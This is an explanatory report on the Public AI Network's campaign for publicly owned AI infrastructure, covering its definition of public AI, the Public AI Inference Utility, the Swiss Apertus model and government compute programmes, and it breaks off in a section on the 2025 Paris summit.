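# The Public AI Network and the campaign for publicly owned AI infrastructure

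## The Public AI Network and what it means by public AI

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers, technologists and policy advocates who want governments and other public-minded bodies to provide AI as infrastructure, much as they provide roads, libraries and broadcasting. It formed in California in 2023 and set out its case in August 2024 in a white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. Its members use "public AI" to mean AI that is open to public use, under public control, and protected from being taken private later.

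The Network has a sister project with a similar name, the Public AI Inference Utility (the Utility). This nonprofit service opened in September 2025 and runs publicly built AI models for anyone to use. Metagov, a nonprofit research lab, backs the Utility, and one of Metagov's co-founders helped start the Network.

Much of the debate concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model by making it predict text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training takes a great deal of computing power for a limited period, while inference, running the trained model to answer requests, takes computing power for every request. Public compute is computing power for training or inference that the public pays for or owns. The usual example is a national supercomputer.

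Developers also differ in how much of a model they release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Meta and DeepSeek have released such models, which people often call open-source. But the World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) explains that these releases leave out the training data and the details of the training process. Fully open models come with both. Apertus, a language model from two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre, is fully open. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page offers its training data, code, weights and methods for others to inspect and reproduce.

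### How the coalition formed

The Network began in the summer of 2023, when Joshua Tan of Metagov, Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge (a Washington group that works on internet and telecoms policy) and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project talked at DWeb Camp, a gathering on the decentralised web that the Internet Archive runs in California. Each had been working separately on part of the idea, according to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025). They met again later that summer to lay the groundwork for a white paper, and that autumn they opened a Slack group.

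The public launch came in August 2024, when the Network, Metagov and Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, held an all-day event with the Library of Congress at the Library. It drew 79 people from more than 60 organisations, and the white paper came out for the occasion. Two founding dates are in circulation because the launch came a year after the Slack group. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Network* (2024), a directory entry from three months before the launch, gives 2023, while counting from the launch or the white paper gives 2024. For the coalition, 2023 is the better date, since its members were already organising by then.

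Eight people signed the white paper. Tan and Brandon Jackson came from Metagov, B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman from the Aspen Institute, Garcia from Public Knowledge, Alex Krasodomski from the London think tank Chatham House, and Flynn Devine from Boundary Object Studio. Klein signed under the name of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose *Public AI* (2024) announced the paper as the work of "SJ Klein and colleagues".

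By Aspen Digital's count, the Network had over 350 members by October 2025, though in such a loose coalition that figure probably measures interest better than commitment. Attendance is firmer evidence of commitment. Over two years, Aspen Digital brought together more than 150 people from over 100 organisations at five in-person meetings, and it helped run a gathering space called Public AI House alongside the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It also found more than 20 references to the white paper in academic articles, civil society papers and blog posts, a modest number given the paper's ambitions but a respectable one for a volunteer coalition's first publication.

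### Who runs it and who pays

Metagov began as a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, and became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. It summarises its work as "We engineer institutions", a line quoted in the Utility's launch press release, Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025). Metagov is the Utility's fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that receives and manages money for a project with no legal entity of its own. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility* entry lists Metagov, under its full name of the Metagovernance Project, as the Utility's parent organisation.

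Metagov is linked to the Network more through people than through legal ties. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Tan and Jacob Taylor, identifies Tan as Metagov's co-founder and research director. Tan is also the Utility's lead maintainer and one of the Network's three founders. Cavello directs Aspen Digital's work on emerging technology and sits on Metagov's board, where Cavello heard about public AI. Outsiders can easily confuse these formally separate organisations because a handful of people work across them.

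The Rockefeller Foundation provided support in late 2023 for building coalitions in neglected areas of AI policy. Aspen Digital credits it and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation with making its two years of convening possible. The Utility's team, which signs its website Public AI and calls the Network its "sister project", names three other funders: Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser; the Future of Life Institute, best known for its campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; and the Center for Cultural Innovation, a Californian organisation that supports artists. The campaign calls for public investment, but its named funding so far has come from private philanthropy, not governments.

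Neither Aspen Digital nor the Utility gives amounts for these credits. Metagov manages the Utility's money, so the Utility's income and spending belong in Metagov's accounts. The convening grants belong in the Aspen Institute's accounts. Because the Network is an informal coalition, it would have little of its own to report.

It is less clear who makes the Network's decisions. Aspen Digital gathers the core members every week and says it runs meetings, writes agendas, coordinates grant applications and helps people agree on priorities. It mentions no board, chair or voting rule. The Network's documents fit this description. The white paper includes a note that it does not represent the views of its signatories' institutions. When the Network sent comments to the US government on a national AI action plan, Public Knowledge's notice of the filing, *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan*,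 listed the organisations whose people took part, including Metagov, Aspen Digital, Simon Fraser University and the Solarpunk AI Initiative. Most likely, the people who choose to help draft a text decide what it says, so other members may not agree with a position published in the Network's name.

Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris summit, also describes its work as building a public option for AI, but it is separate from both the Network and the Utility. It is much larger, and EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that it is mobilising $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI also uses the Swiss model, in an experimental chatbot of its own.

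### Where the idea came from

The Network's main intellectual source is the idea of a public option, a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, two American law professors, set out the general theory in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. Public libraries operate alongside bookshops, and the post office alongside couriers, and each guarantees that everyone can get the service at a price they can afford. In its white paper, the Public AI Network (2024) draws on the book when it describes how infrastructure shapes a society and when it asks which AI capabilities a society should make universal.

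Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, published an essay under the same title in 2022. The Network cites it when its argument moves from access to competition. On this view, a public option matters even to people who never use it, because private firms have to hold down prices and keep up quality if their customers can always leave for a decent low-cost public service. Coyle made the point at the Network's seminar in January 2024, saying that the focus on ethics in AI was "too narrow" and that people needed to think about incentives and business models. A public service puts this pressure on private firms only if it is good enough that their customers might really switch.

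The phrase "public AI" is newer. The white paper credits it, "to our knowledge", to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who published "Build AI by the People, for the People" in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. In April 2023, in a *Slate* essay with Henry Farrell, they had used the older term and called for a public option in AI. In Britain, Haydn Belfield proposed a state-backed "BritGPT" in May 2023, and a year later Jackson, one of the white paper's authors, argued for a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. The founders at DWeb Camp therefore picked up an idea that several people had reached at about the same time. The Network added a definition, which it worked out in open discussions before publishing.

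### The definition

The Public AI Network describes its definition of public AI as a "minimum viable set of requirements". A system must have all three features in the definition, each of which has its own short checklist.

Public access means that the system "expands access to essential capabilities", "levels the playing field", and is "universally available for free or at-cost". Essential capabilities are those people need to take part in public life. The system may charge users, but only enough to cover its costs. Publishing the code is not enough, because language, geography and money can keep people from using a tool that is nominally open to them. The Network's precedents are the flat postal rate that the United States introduced in 1851, which made it affordable to send a letter across the continent, and Britain's National Health Service, which is free at the point of use.

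Public accountability means that the system "prioritizes public benefit" and stays in line with public goals and values, and that the "public has ultimate control". Public control is the most demanding part of the whole definition, and audits and transparency are not enough to achieve it. The Network wants the public involved from planning to maintenance, with binding oversight and a way to make developers change course when people object. It doesn't settle on one way to do this, but mentions regulators, development inside public institutions, data trusts and citizens' assemblies (panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a question). Accountability can also mean that a public system refuses some tasks, such as those that would help a disinformation campaign, even where users would pay for them.

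The third feature, permanent public goods, covers funding and ownership. The system must be "sustainably funded and maintained", reward shared effort, and prevent "private enclosure", in which an owner takes private control of something people had held in common. The paper's first version called this feature "Permanently Public", which the Network changed in the October 2024 revision. Public ownership is the traditional way to secure permanence, but the Network also accepts other means, including philanthropy and public-private partnerships, provided that the early funders cannot capture the result.

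That feature is harder to achieve for a service than for a model. Economists usually reserve the term "public good" for things that one person can use without leaving less for the next. Published weights fit that description because a copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing from anyone else, but inference doesn't, because each answer uses computing power that somebody has to keep paying for. According to the white paper, public model builders without public compute have to release their work as open source if they want people to use it, and then remain dependent on outside money while hosting companies profit from running their models. Its source is a talk to the Network's seminar about GPT-SW3, a Swedish public model. The Utility is partly an attempt to make published models available as a usable service.

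The Public AI Network gives governments the leading role, but it uses "public" to hold together a coalition around the common good, not to mean "state". It says it hopes the word can be "vague but exciting", a phrase from the early history of the World Wide Web. The vagueness has had drawbacks. The World Economic Forum's explainer first defines public AI as something that governments build and own, then adds a correction in brackets that it need not be only governments. It compares public AI with the BBC, the physics laboratory CERN, the post office, utilities and libraries, and finds that each captures part of the idea. The difficulty, it says, is that governments have usually built infrastructure to fill gaps left by private firms, whereas public AI would run alongside an existing private network.

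### Neighbouring ideas

Open-source AI is the idea closest to public AI. The Public AI Network supports openness but thinks the term "open-source" leaves too much undecided, especially who steers development, and complains that companies have used such language for their own ends. Even a fully open model can fall outside the network's definition of public AI. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a nonprofit with a strong record of publishing how it builds its models. But Sanders and Schneier point out in Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* that it relies on Google and NVIDIA for computing power and is not under public control, unlike the public projects in Switzerland and Spain. The remark about computing power is awkward for the campaign too, because the Utility's home page, Public AI's *Try Apertus*, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners.

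A country has sovereign AI when it can build or run AI without depending on foreign firms. A government could achieve this by subsidising a domestic company that sells a closed product at a high price, but its citizens would have neither cheap access nor any say. The Public AI Network sees sovereign programmes mainly as an opportunity, because a state that is already spending money to escape foreign suppliers could spend it on something its public controls. The campaign often conflates public and sovereign AI, however. The Utility advertises itself as a service for "public and sovereign AI models", which is convenient when the partners are national institutions but blurs a distinction that the network's definition of public AI depends on.

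Mozilla uses the term "public AI" more broadly. Its September 2024 report described public AI as a sphere of initiatives that would complement the commercial market and widen access for nonprofits, governments and companies with socially beneficial goals. Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* summarises the accompanying proposals, which include antitrust action and protections for workers. This is a programme for a healthier AI industry, and a well-meaning company can belong to it, whereas the Network's definition would first require that company to hand ultimate control to the public. Mozilla nonetheless helps to fund the Utility, and the white paper thanks Nik Marda, who leads Mozilla's technical work on AI governance.

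*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a later white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, defines public AI by a system's public attributes (open and accessible components), public functions (serving stated public goals) and public control. The main difference from the earlier definition is that permanence is no longer a separate criterion, though both require control. Jackson reviewed the paper for the Network.

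### Three hard cases

A free commercial chatbot meets part of one feature of public AI, public access, for as long as its owner finds that worthwhile. Anyone with a connection can use it without paying, but the company can change the price or anything else about the product. Consulting the public does not alter this, because the Network's test is ultimate control. The white paper cites, as a promising experiment, an exercise in which Anthropic asked members of the public to help write the principles for a model, but an exercise of that kind leaves the final say with the company.

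A company's open-weight model comes closer, but the Public AI Network still classes Meta's Llama as private, alongside ChatGPT and Claude. Downloaded copies have a kind of permanence because Meta cannot recall them. However, Meta still controls the next version and who gets it. In July 2024 it declined to give the European Union a version of Llama that handles images as well as text, which the Network cites as an example of a firm withdrawing from a regulated market. Most people also lack the hardware to run a large model, so downloadable weights do not give them useful access.

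The definition has no rule for AI systems that are only partly public. For example, a public library could run Llama, which Meta owns, on public computers and offer it free to everyone. The white paper lists its examples separately by layer (compute, data, models and applications), so the sensible reading is that the library's service counts as public and the model does not. This matters because almost nothing in AI today is public at every layer.

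A state-owned model that only the state can use does not meet the requirement of public access, and an intelligence agency's private system is a clear example. A diagnostic model inside a public health service is a less clear case. Patients do not use it themselves, but the Public AI Network writes of access to AI's "capabilities and benefits", and free treatment that draws on the model could count as a benefit.

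State ownership does not guarantee accountability to the public either. The white paper lists Falcon among its public models. A research institute of the Abu Dhabi government built Falcon and released its weights, so anyone can download it, but the United Arab Emirates is not a democracy and its residents cannot vote out the people who direct the institute. The Network limits its confidence in ordinary public oversight to "countries with healthy democracies". Falcon belongs on the list only if "ultimate control" by the public means little more than that a state paid for the model, which is not what the phrase appears to mean.

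## The Public AI Inference Utility and the Swiss model Apertus

The Utility and Apertus both became public on 2 September 2025. EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano had built the model as the Swiss AI Initiative, and they needed other organisations to run it for people who could not run it themselves. In Switzerland, Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, took on business customers and the participants in a national series of hackathons, while the Utility took on everyone abroad, according to the Initiative's launch announcement. The Utility drew Swiss users too. In Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, Imanol Schlag, the ETH researcher who co-leads Apertus, recalls that one of the first tools built on it answered tax questions in Zurich.

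### Building Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller one suits individual use, and the larger one needs a server with several GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training the larger model took three months on 4,096 GPUs of Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, according to Schlag in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*. That comes to nearly nine million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) if every chip ran throughout. CSCS had set aside just over ten million for Apertus and several specialised models, so this run probably used most of the allocation. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, also funded the work, and Swisscom contributed.

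The launch announcement puts the number of languages in the training data at more than 1,000, and the Utility's launch page puts it at more than 1,500. The Swiss AI Initiative's technical report gives the exact number, 1,811, which is consistent with both, and identifies the source of the text as FineWeb-2, a public web collection. About 40% of the text was not in English. Apertus works well in far fewer than 1,811 languages. The later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, covered 149, and Schlag describes the result as conversational in "dozens".

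The builders used only publicly available data and respected robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. They also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to pages crawled years before. This matters because many publishers began blocking AI crawlers only after ChatGPT appeared. Schlag puts the loss at 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The team then filtered out personal details and toxic text, and trained with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the learning signal so that the model cannot memorise a passage whole. In the team's tests, this method suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models.

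The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary for the latest version of Apertus a C for transparency. The summary discloses that the developers used crawlers but not how they used them. The grade is awkward for a model whose main selling point is openness, but it applies only to the summary, and outsiders can inspect the data itself.

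### Performance at launch and since

Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* reported on launch day that Apertus was roughly level with Llama 3, which Meta had released in 2024 and had already replaced. The technical report claims that Apertus has the best multilingual results of any fully open model of its size, and better results than some open-weight models. Apertus was weaker on general knowledge. Codesota's *Apertus-70B*, an entry in an index of test results, records that the larger model scored 65.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and ranks it 57th among the models listed.

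Some ordinary users were harsher, calling Apertus "unusable" within weeks, as Ibrahim (2026) recounts in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on the model, told her that it had started about two years behind the best American models. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, found that Apertus, despite its openness, reproduced biases already present in the large commercial systems.

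The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The team continued training the previous models, adding 4 trillion tokens to the smaller and 2 trillion to the larger. The new versions accept images and, experimentally, speech. They can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and have an optional "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* states that the model cannot call outside tools while thinking. This is a significant restriction for agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, because they usually need to reason and use tools together.

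The team released Apertus 1.5 without benchmark results, which it promised for the following weeks, so the best early evidence of how it compares with current models comes from companies that tried it. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, found clear improvement in translation, vision and reasoning, but told Ibrahim that Apertus still trailed other open-weight models when used as an agent. In the team's own published tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model had scored well below open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Researchers at Swiss universities can now compare the models themselves, because CSCS offers them Apertus 1.5 on the same service as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Google's Gemma 4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

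The gap with the frontier labs is even larger, which the builders acknowledge. Schlag said in the CSCS (2026) release announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" and is meant to give organisations something trustworthy to build on. That choice explains some of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, told Ibrahim that a fully open developer has to forgo some data, which hurts performance. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, according to the roadmap.

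### What Swiss organisations made of it

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had counted more than four million downloads of Apertus by September 2026, up from 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation can download the same files many times and never use them. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, but conceded that the practical value was still an open question.

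The Canton of Ticino is the best-documented case. Its staff translate confidential documents between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and data protection rules require them to remove personal details before using an online translator. Artificialy built the canton a translation tool from the smaller Apertus model, which runs in the canton's own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the model scored 90% on the company's translation tests before extra training and 94% after it, against 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. The comparison favours Apertus, because Scout had apparently had no such training and Artificialy was testing its own product. The canton had been using a tool built on Mixtral, an open-weight French model, and switched partly because it could find out what data Apertus was trained on. About 100 employees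 were to try the new tool first.

Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, run Apertus on their own machines to prepare a daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical models.

Liip, a Zurich web agency, was more cautious and had not used Apertus for any client by September 2026. It tried the model in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for questions about the city, and found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers and more often declined to answer when it lacked the information. But the sources still did not always support every part of an answer, which is what Liip cares about most. Large companies already had other options when Apertus appeared. UBS, Switzerland's biggest bank, was working with OpenAI and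 Microsoft.

Apertus has therefore found a niche in translation and in work with sensitive documents, where control of the data matters more than the model's ability. Confidential work requires self-hosting, so Ticino and Bajour both run the model themselves and do not need the Utility. The Utility is most useful to people who want to try Apertus and to developers who lack the hardware to run it.

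### How the Utility answers a request

People can use the Utility through a chat site or a programming interface. The chat site works much like ChatGPT and runs on Open WebUI, an existing program whose code is public. The programming interface lets other software send questions directly and accepts the same format as OpenAI's, so developers can switch an existing program over with few changes. Developers can also reach the Utility through Hugging Face, and it was free for up to 20 requests a minute at the time of the announcement by Hugging Face (2025).

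*How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes how a request moves through the part of the system that runs on Amazon's cloud. A firewall screens the traffic and an Amazon service checks the user's identity. A gateway then applies usage limits and passes the question on, while Amazon's safety filters check it for prohibited topics. According to *Behind the scenes* (2026), a post on the Utility's site, the filters also look for personal data and attempts to trick the model, and they add 5 to 8% to the waiting time. The question then reaches a server running vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and computes its answers. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model runs on ordinary Intel processors, and the larger Apertus model runs on GPUs.

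The chat site can add material before sending a question to the model. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes a "national system prompt" (standing instructions for the model) for Switzerland and another for Singapore. Users can also type a hash sign to draw on a collection of national documents, and the site can search the web.

Partners lend the Utility computing clusters in several countries, and a load balancer sends each request to one with spare capacity. Some requests go to Amazon's cloud. In the first weeks, a good deal of the traffic went to Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. When Amazon's Swiss machines produced an answer, the screen displayed a small notice identifying them as the source.

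### What happens to users' data

The Utility does not train models on users' conversations or publish them unless users choose to allow it. Under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* (2025), dated ten days after the launch, Metagov is legally responsible for the data. It keeps technical logs for up to 90 days, removes deleted chats from its active systems within 30 days and keeps backups for 90 days. At that time, it did not encrypt stored data and had not commissioned a formal security audit, and it asked people not to use the service for anything sensitive.

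The privacy promise is also limited because a question may go to an outside model provider, and according to the terms, Metagov does not control what that provider keeps or does with it. It is also uncertain where user data is stored. Jourdan and colleagues write that using Amazon's Zurich region kept the data within Swiss jurisdiction, but the terms list local storage outside the United States as something the service does not offer. The two accounts may describe different parts of the system or different dates, but a user who needed Swiss storage could not have relied on the terms to guarantee it.

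Users can join the "data flywheel", a scheme for turning conversations into public training material. A user picks a chat, chooses an open licence and decides whether to appear under a username, under a pseudonym or anonymously. The chat goes into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Users can attach a request such as "do not train", but nothing enforces it, and they cannot fully retract a chat once others have copied it. A separate setting lets approved researchers study a user's chats, usually for at most 180 days, without publishing them.

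The idea behind the flywheel is that commercial developers, unlike public ones, learn from millions of conversations. In September 2026 the Apertus team announced another source of such data, an arrangement with the Swiss privacy company Proton that lets users of its assistant Lumo volunteer feedback to improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

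### Capacity and use

According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), the Utility had more than 115,000 GPU-hours for September, its first month, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. That equals about 160 GPUs running continuously. "Airbus for AI", a 2025 proposal for a multinational AI lab, implies a price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, which would make the month's allocation worth roughly $170,000. Amazon gave credits of about $124,000 to run 24 GPUs for three months, or some $2.40 per GPU-hour, and at that price the allocation would be worth about $275,000. Training the larger Apertus model took more than 70 times as many GPU-hours as the Utility had that month.

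All of this describes the capacity offered, not how much people used. The Utility's team compared it to what a city the size of Geneva spends on consumer AI computing in a month, but didn't show how it reached the comparison. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users, half the peak it attributed to Meta's Llama 3 launch. Amazon's credits lasted much longer than the team had projected. *Behind the scenes* attributes this to efficient engineering, though lower demand than planned would have had the same effect.

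The user counts are rough and come from the Utility and its suppliers. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives*, a case study by CUDO Compute, which supplied an eight-GPU server in Norway, reports more than 20,000 users within weeks and 1,000 simultaneous sessions. If both figures cover the whole service, most of the early users came in the first week. By June 2026, Jourdan and colleagues, who include Tan as well as Amazon and Intel staff, were describing "thousands of active users daily". None of these accounts gives the number of questions answered or GPU-hours used, which would be better measures of a utility.

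The service was still running and adding features in the second half of 2026. It put Apertus 1.5 online on the day the model was released, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced that people could now talk to the smaller model without logging in.

### The partners beyond Switzerland

The Public AI team says it supports the work of model builders including the Swiss AI Initiative, AI Singapore, AI Sweden and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. AI Singapore supplies computing power and has its SEA-LION models on the service. Future AGI's *PublicAI models & pricing*, an outside listing of nine models on the Utility, includes the Barcelona centre's ALIA and Salamandra, but the centre is not among the named donors of computing power. The listing has no Swedish model and the donor lists have no Swedish machines, so the team's statement is the only evidence of its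 support for AI Sweden.

The same listing includes different kinds of "public" model. Two of the nine are versions of SEA-LION that AI Singapore adapted from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Three more are Olmo models from Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit that Sanders and Schneier do not consider publicly controlled.

### The Utility against the Network's criteria

Of the requirements in the Network's definition, the Utility comes closest to meeting the one on public access. Anyone over 18 with an internet connection can use it free, and since July 2026 without an account. The team wants to add paid "Plus" and "Pro" tiers, which the definition allows if they only cover costs. However, the terms describe the Utility as a research and educational service with no guarantee of availability, which is less than people expect from a water or electricity company. A free model also makes access to AI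 more equal only for the tasks it does well, which for Apertus are mainly translation and multilingual conversation.

The Utility offers the public more openness than control. Its team describes its funding, choice of models and operating principles as fully open, and invites communities to decide on their national system prompts. Yet under the terms, Metagov can change the service or close any account for any reason, and users have no vote or binding appeal. Metagov is an American nonprofit operating under Massachusetts law, so Swiss voters have no more control over it than over OpenAI. They have a little more control over Apertus, because public institutions build it. But Schlag says the charter of values that guides the model's answers reflects "our current view", meaning the developers' view. The Network requires that the public have ultimate control, and neither the service nor the model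 yet meets that requirement.

Apertus is more permanent than the Utility, because nobody can withdraw its published weights and Swiss public institutions are paying for the next version. The Utility depends on donated computing power and what its team calls advertising subsidies, and the team hopes that states will fund it in the long run. In *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI promises to show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech", but Amazon is first on the list of launch partners.

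Amazon's 24 GPUs, running all month, would have supplied only about 15% of the GPU hours available at launch. The utility depends more on Amazon's software, which checks identities, filters questions and stores conversations. The team could replace that software, given time, and it had the CUDO server in Norway handling questions within hours without Amazon's help. Funding is harder to replace, because the Amazon credits were a fixed sum, though they lasted longer than the three months the team had budgeted for. At the end of November 2025 the team began adding cheaper Intel processors, also in Amazon's cloud. The terms allow Metagov to suspend or end the service at any time. If it did, Apertus would still be available, but people without the hardware to run it would have to use Swisscom, Microsoft or another commercial host.

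## What the campaign asks of governments

The Utility's team wants states to fund one service. The Network's white paper calls for much broader public investment in horizontal platforms, vertical platforms and new public goods.

Horizontal platforms are components that many developers can share, such as computing power, datasets, models and technical standards. Canada's AI Compute Access programme is one of the Network's examples. Such platforms are meant to protect competition. A company that controls the chips, the model and the app can put rivals at a disadvantage at every stage, but this is harder if those rivals can get each component from a public supplier.

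A vertical platform is a complete service, from the machines to the product people use. The Network's example to follow is the BBC, from the earlier technology of broadcasting. In 2024 the Network could not name a public AI utility of this kind. The Utility, which opened a year later, is the closest so far, although others own the models it runs and the machines it runs them on.

New public goods are tools that private firms have little reason to build, such as a public AI tutor or a very local weather forecaster. The Network expects these projects to be useful beyond their original purpose, because the internet and the web grew out of specialised research projects. It also expects shared building blocks to make a full public service much cheaper to start. Savings are plausible for the initial cost, but less so for the running costs.

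### Four ways governments already provide AI

Governments were spending money on AI before the Network asked them to. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) sorts these efforts into four approaches.

| Approach | What the government does | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Obtains AI resources from private firms | The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource | Dependence on dominant firms and little expertise of its own |
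| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and nonprofit institutes | Empire AI in New York State | Needs long-term money and coordination to reach a useful scale |
| State-corporate fusion | Steers companies that it owns or invests in | China and the United Arab Emirates | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | Builds and runs AI resources alongside private ones | Japan's ABCI computing system, open to researchers and companies | Needs sustained spending and skilled public staff |

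Many countries mix these approaches. Outsourcing is the quickest, but it can leave the public with little when the contract ends. India's national programme obtained access to more than 18,000 GPUs from ten companies, which still own the machines and agreed to discounted rates for an initial 36 months. The Network's requirement of permanence would rule out an arrangement that lapsed after that.

Sitaraman and Parek use "public AI" for any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, so they include programmes that the Network's definition would exclude. They classify the Emirati model Falcon as a public option because a state funds and runs it.

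### The Network's advice to Washington

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on a national AI Action Plan, and the Network submitted some. According to Public Knowledge's summary, the Network said the government should focus on developing "the physical and digital infrastructure for public artificial intelligence".

Public Knowledge also filed its own comments, written by Nick Garcia, one of the Network's three founders. They describe more fully what such a policy might involve, but represent only Public Knowledge's position. In *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, Garcia (2025) asks the government to invest directly in public compute instead of subsidising private data centres. The computers could be in national laboratories and universities, or in smaller local programmes run through schools and libraries. Garcia wants entrepreneurs, small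 businesses and individuals to have access as well as academics.

Garcia's other two requests are for open data and publicly owned models. The Library of Congress could curate more datasets for AI training, and federal agencies could develop models themselves. Part of the argument for building models is that an agency that has organised its work around a company's closed system may find it expensive to switch and hard to check how the system reaches its decisions.

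On copyright, Garcia argues that existing American law permits training on copyrighted works and that compulsory licences would drive out small companies and nonprofits. The Apertus team was more restrictive and honoured website owners' opt-outs. Public model builders therefore disagree in practice about how much to take without permission, and a government that funds them would have to choose between these approaches.

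Any effect of the Network's comments is hard to trace. NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses to the consultation. The finished plan did recommend an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which Garcia had supported, but NAIRR already had backing in both parties. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Public Knowledge welcomed the plan's support for open models and for research on AI evaluation, and said that some of the experts' messages had reached the White House, but it found the plan "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science".

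### The programmes the campaign supports

NAIRR gives American researchers access to computing power, data, models and training. The US National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the foundation's research infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) says it will run the new operations centre with its counterpart at the University of Texas, under a five-year, $35 million award.

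That award pays more for organisation than for computing hardware. NSF says the centre will coordinate the organisations that provide resources, run the national portal, and support and train users. At the prices quoted for the Utility, $7 million a year would buy roughly three to five million GPU-hours, about a third to a half of the number used to train the larger Apertus model.

The private partners also make it less clear whether NAIRR counts as public AI. During the pilot, Amazon supplied computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to models and tools. Sitaraman and Parek note the criticism that this arrangement could strengthen the large cloud companies. The Network's white paper nonetheless lists NAIRR as public compute. The Network has supported the programme from outside, and there is no sign that it helped design or run NAIRR.

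California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law behind it, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. Most of the law sets transparency rules for frontier labs, but one part creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Aspen Digital calls the law "an important public AI law" and describes CalCompute as governed by academics, labour organisations, technologists and public interest advocates. Under the law, however, these people must first recommend how CalCompute should be governed and what it would cost.

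The law sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the consortium's report but provides no money. Its CalCompute provisions take effect only once the legislature funds them, so passing the law did not secure any computing power. Aspen Digital does not claim that it or the Network helped get the law passed.

The European Union has gone furthest in paying for computing hardware. Its AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where researchers and smaller companies can get computing time and technical help. The European Commission had selected 19 by October 2025. The gigafactories it announced in February 2025 would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would share the cost. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories.

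An AI factory can provide public compute without producing a public model, because a company may use its time there to build a closed product. Private investors have partly paid for the gigafactories, which also raises the question of who controls them. The Network has not claimed a role in either programme, but some of its members have proposed a body that could use the machines.

### The Paris summit and Current AI

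The Network had its best opportunity to meet the people building public models at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It hosted Public AI House with Aspen Digital and the Stichting Internet Archive, the Internet Archive's Dutch foundation. Aspen Digital also helped run a workshop on whether AI would assist workers or replace them.

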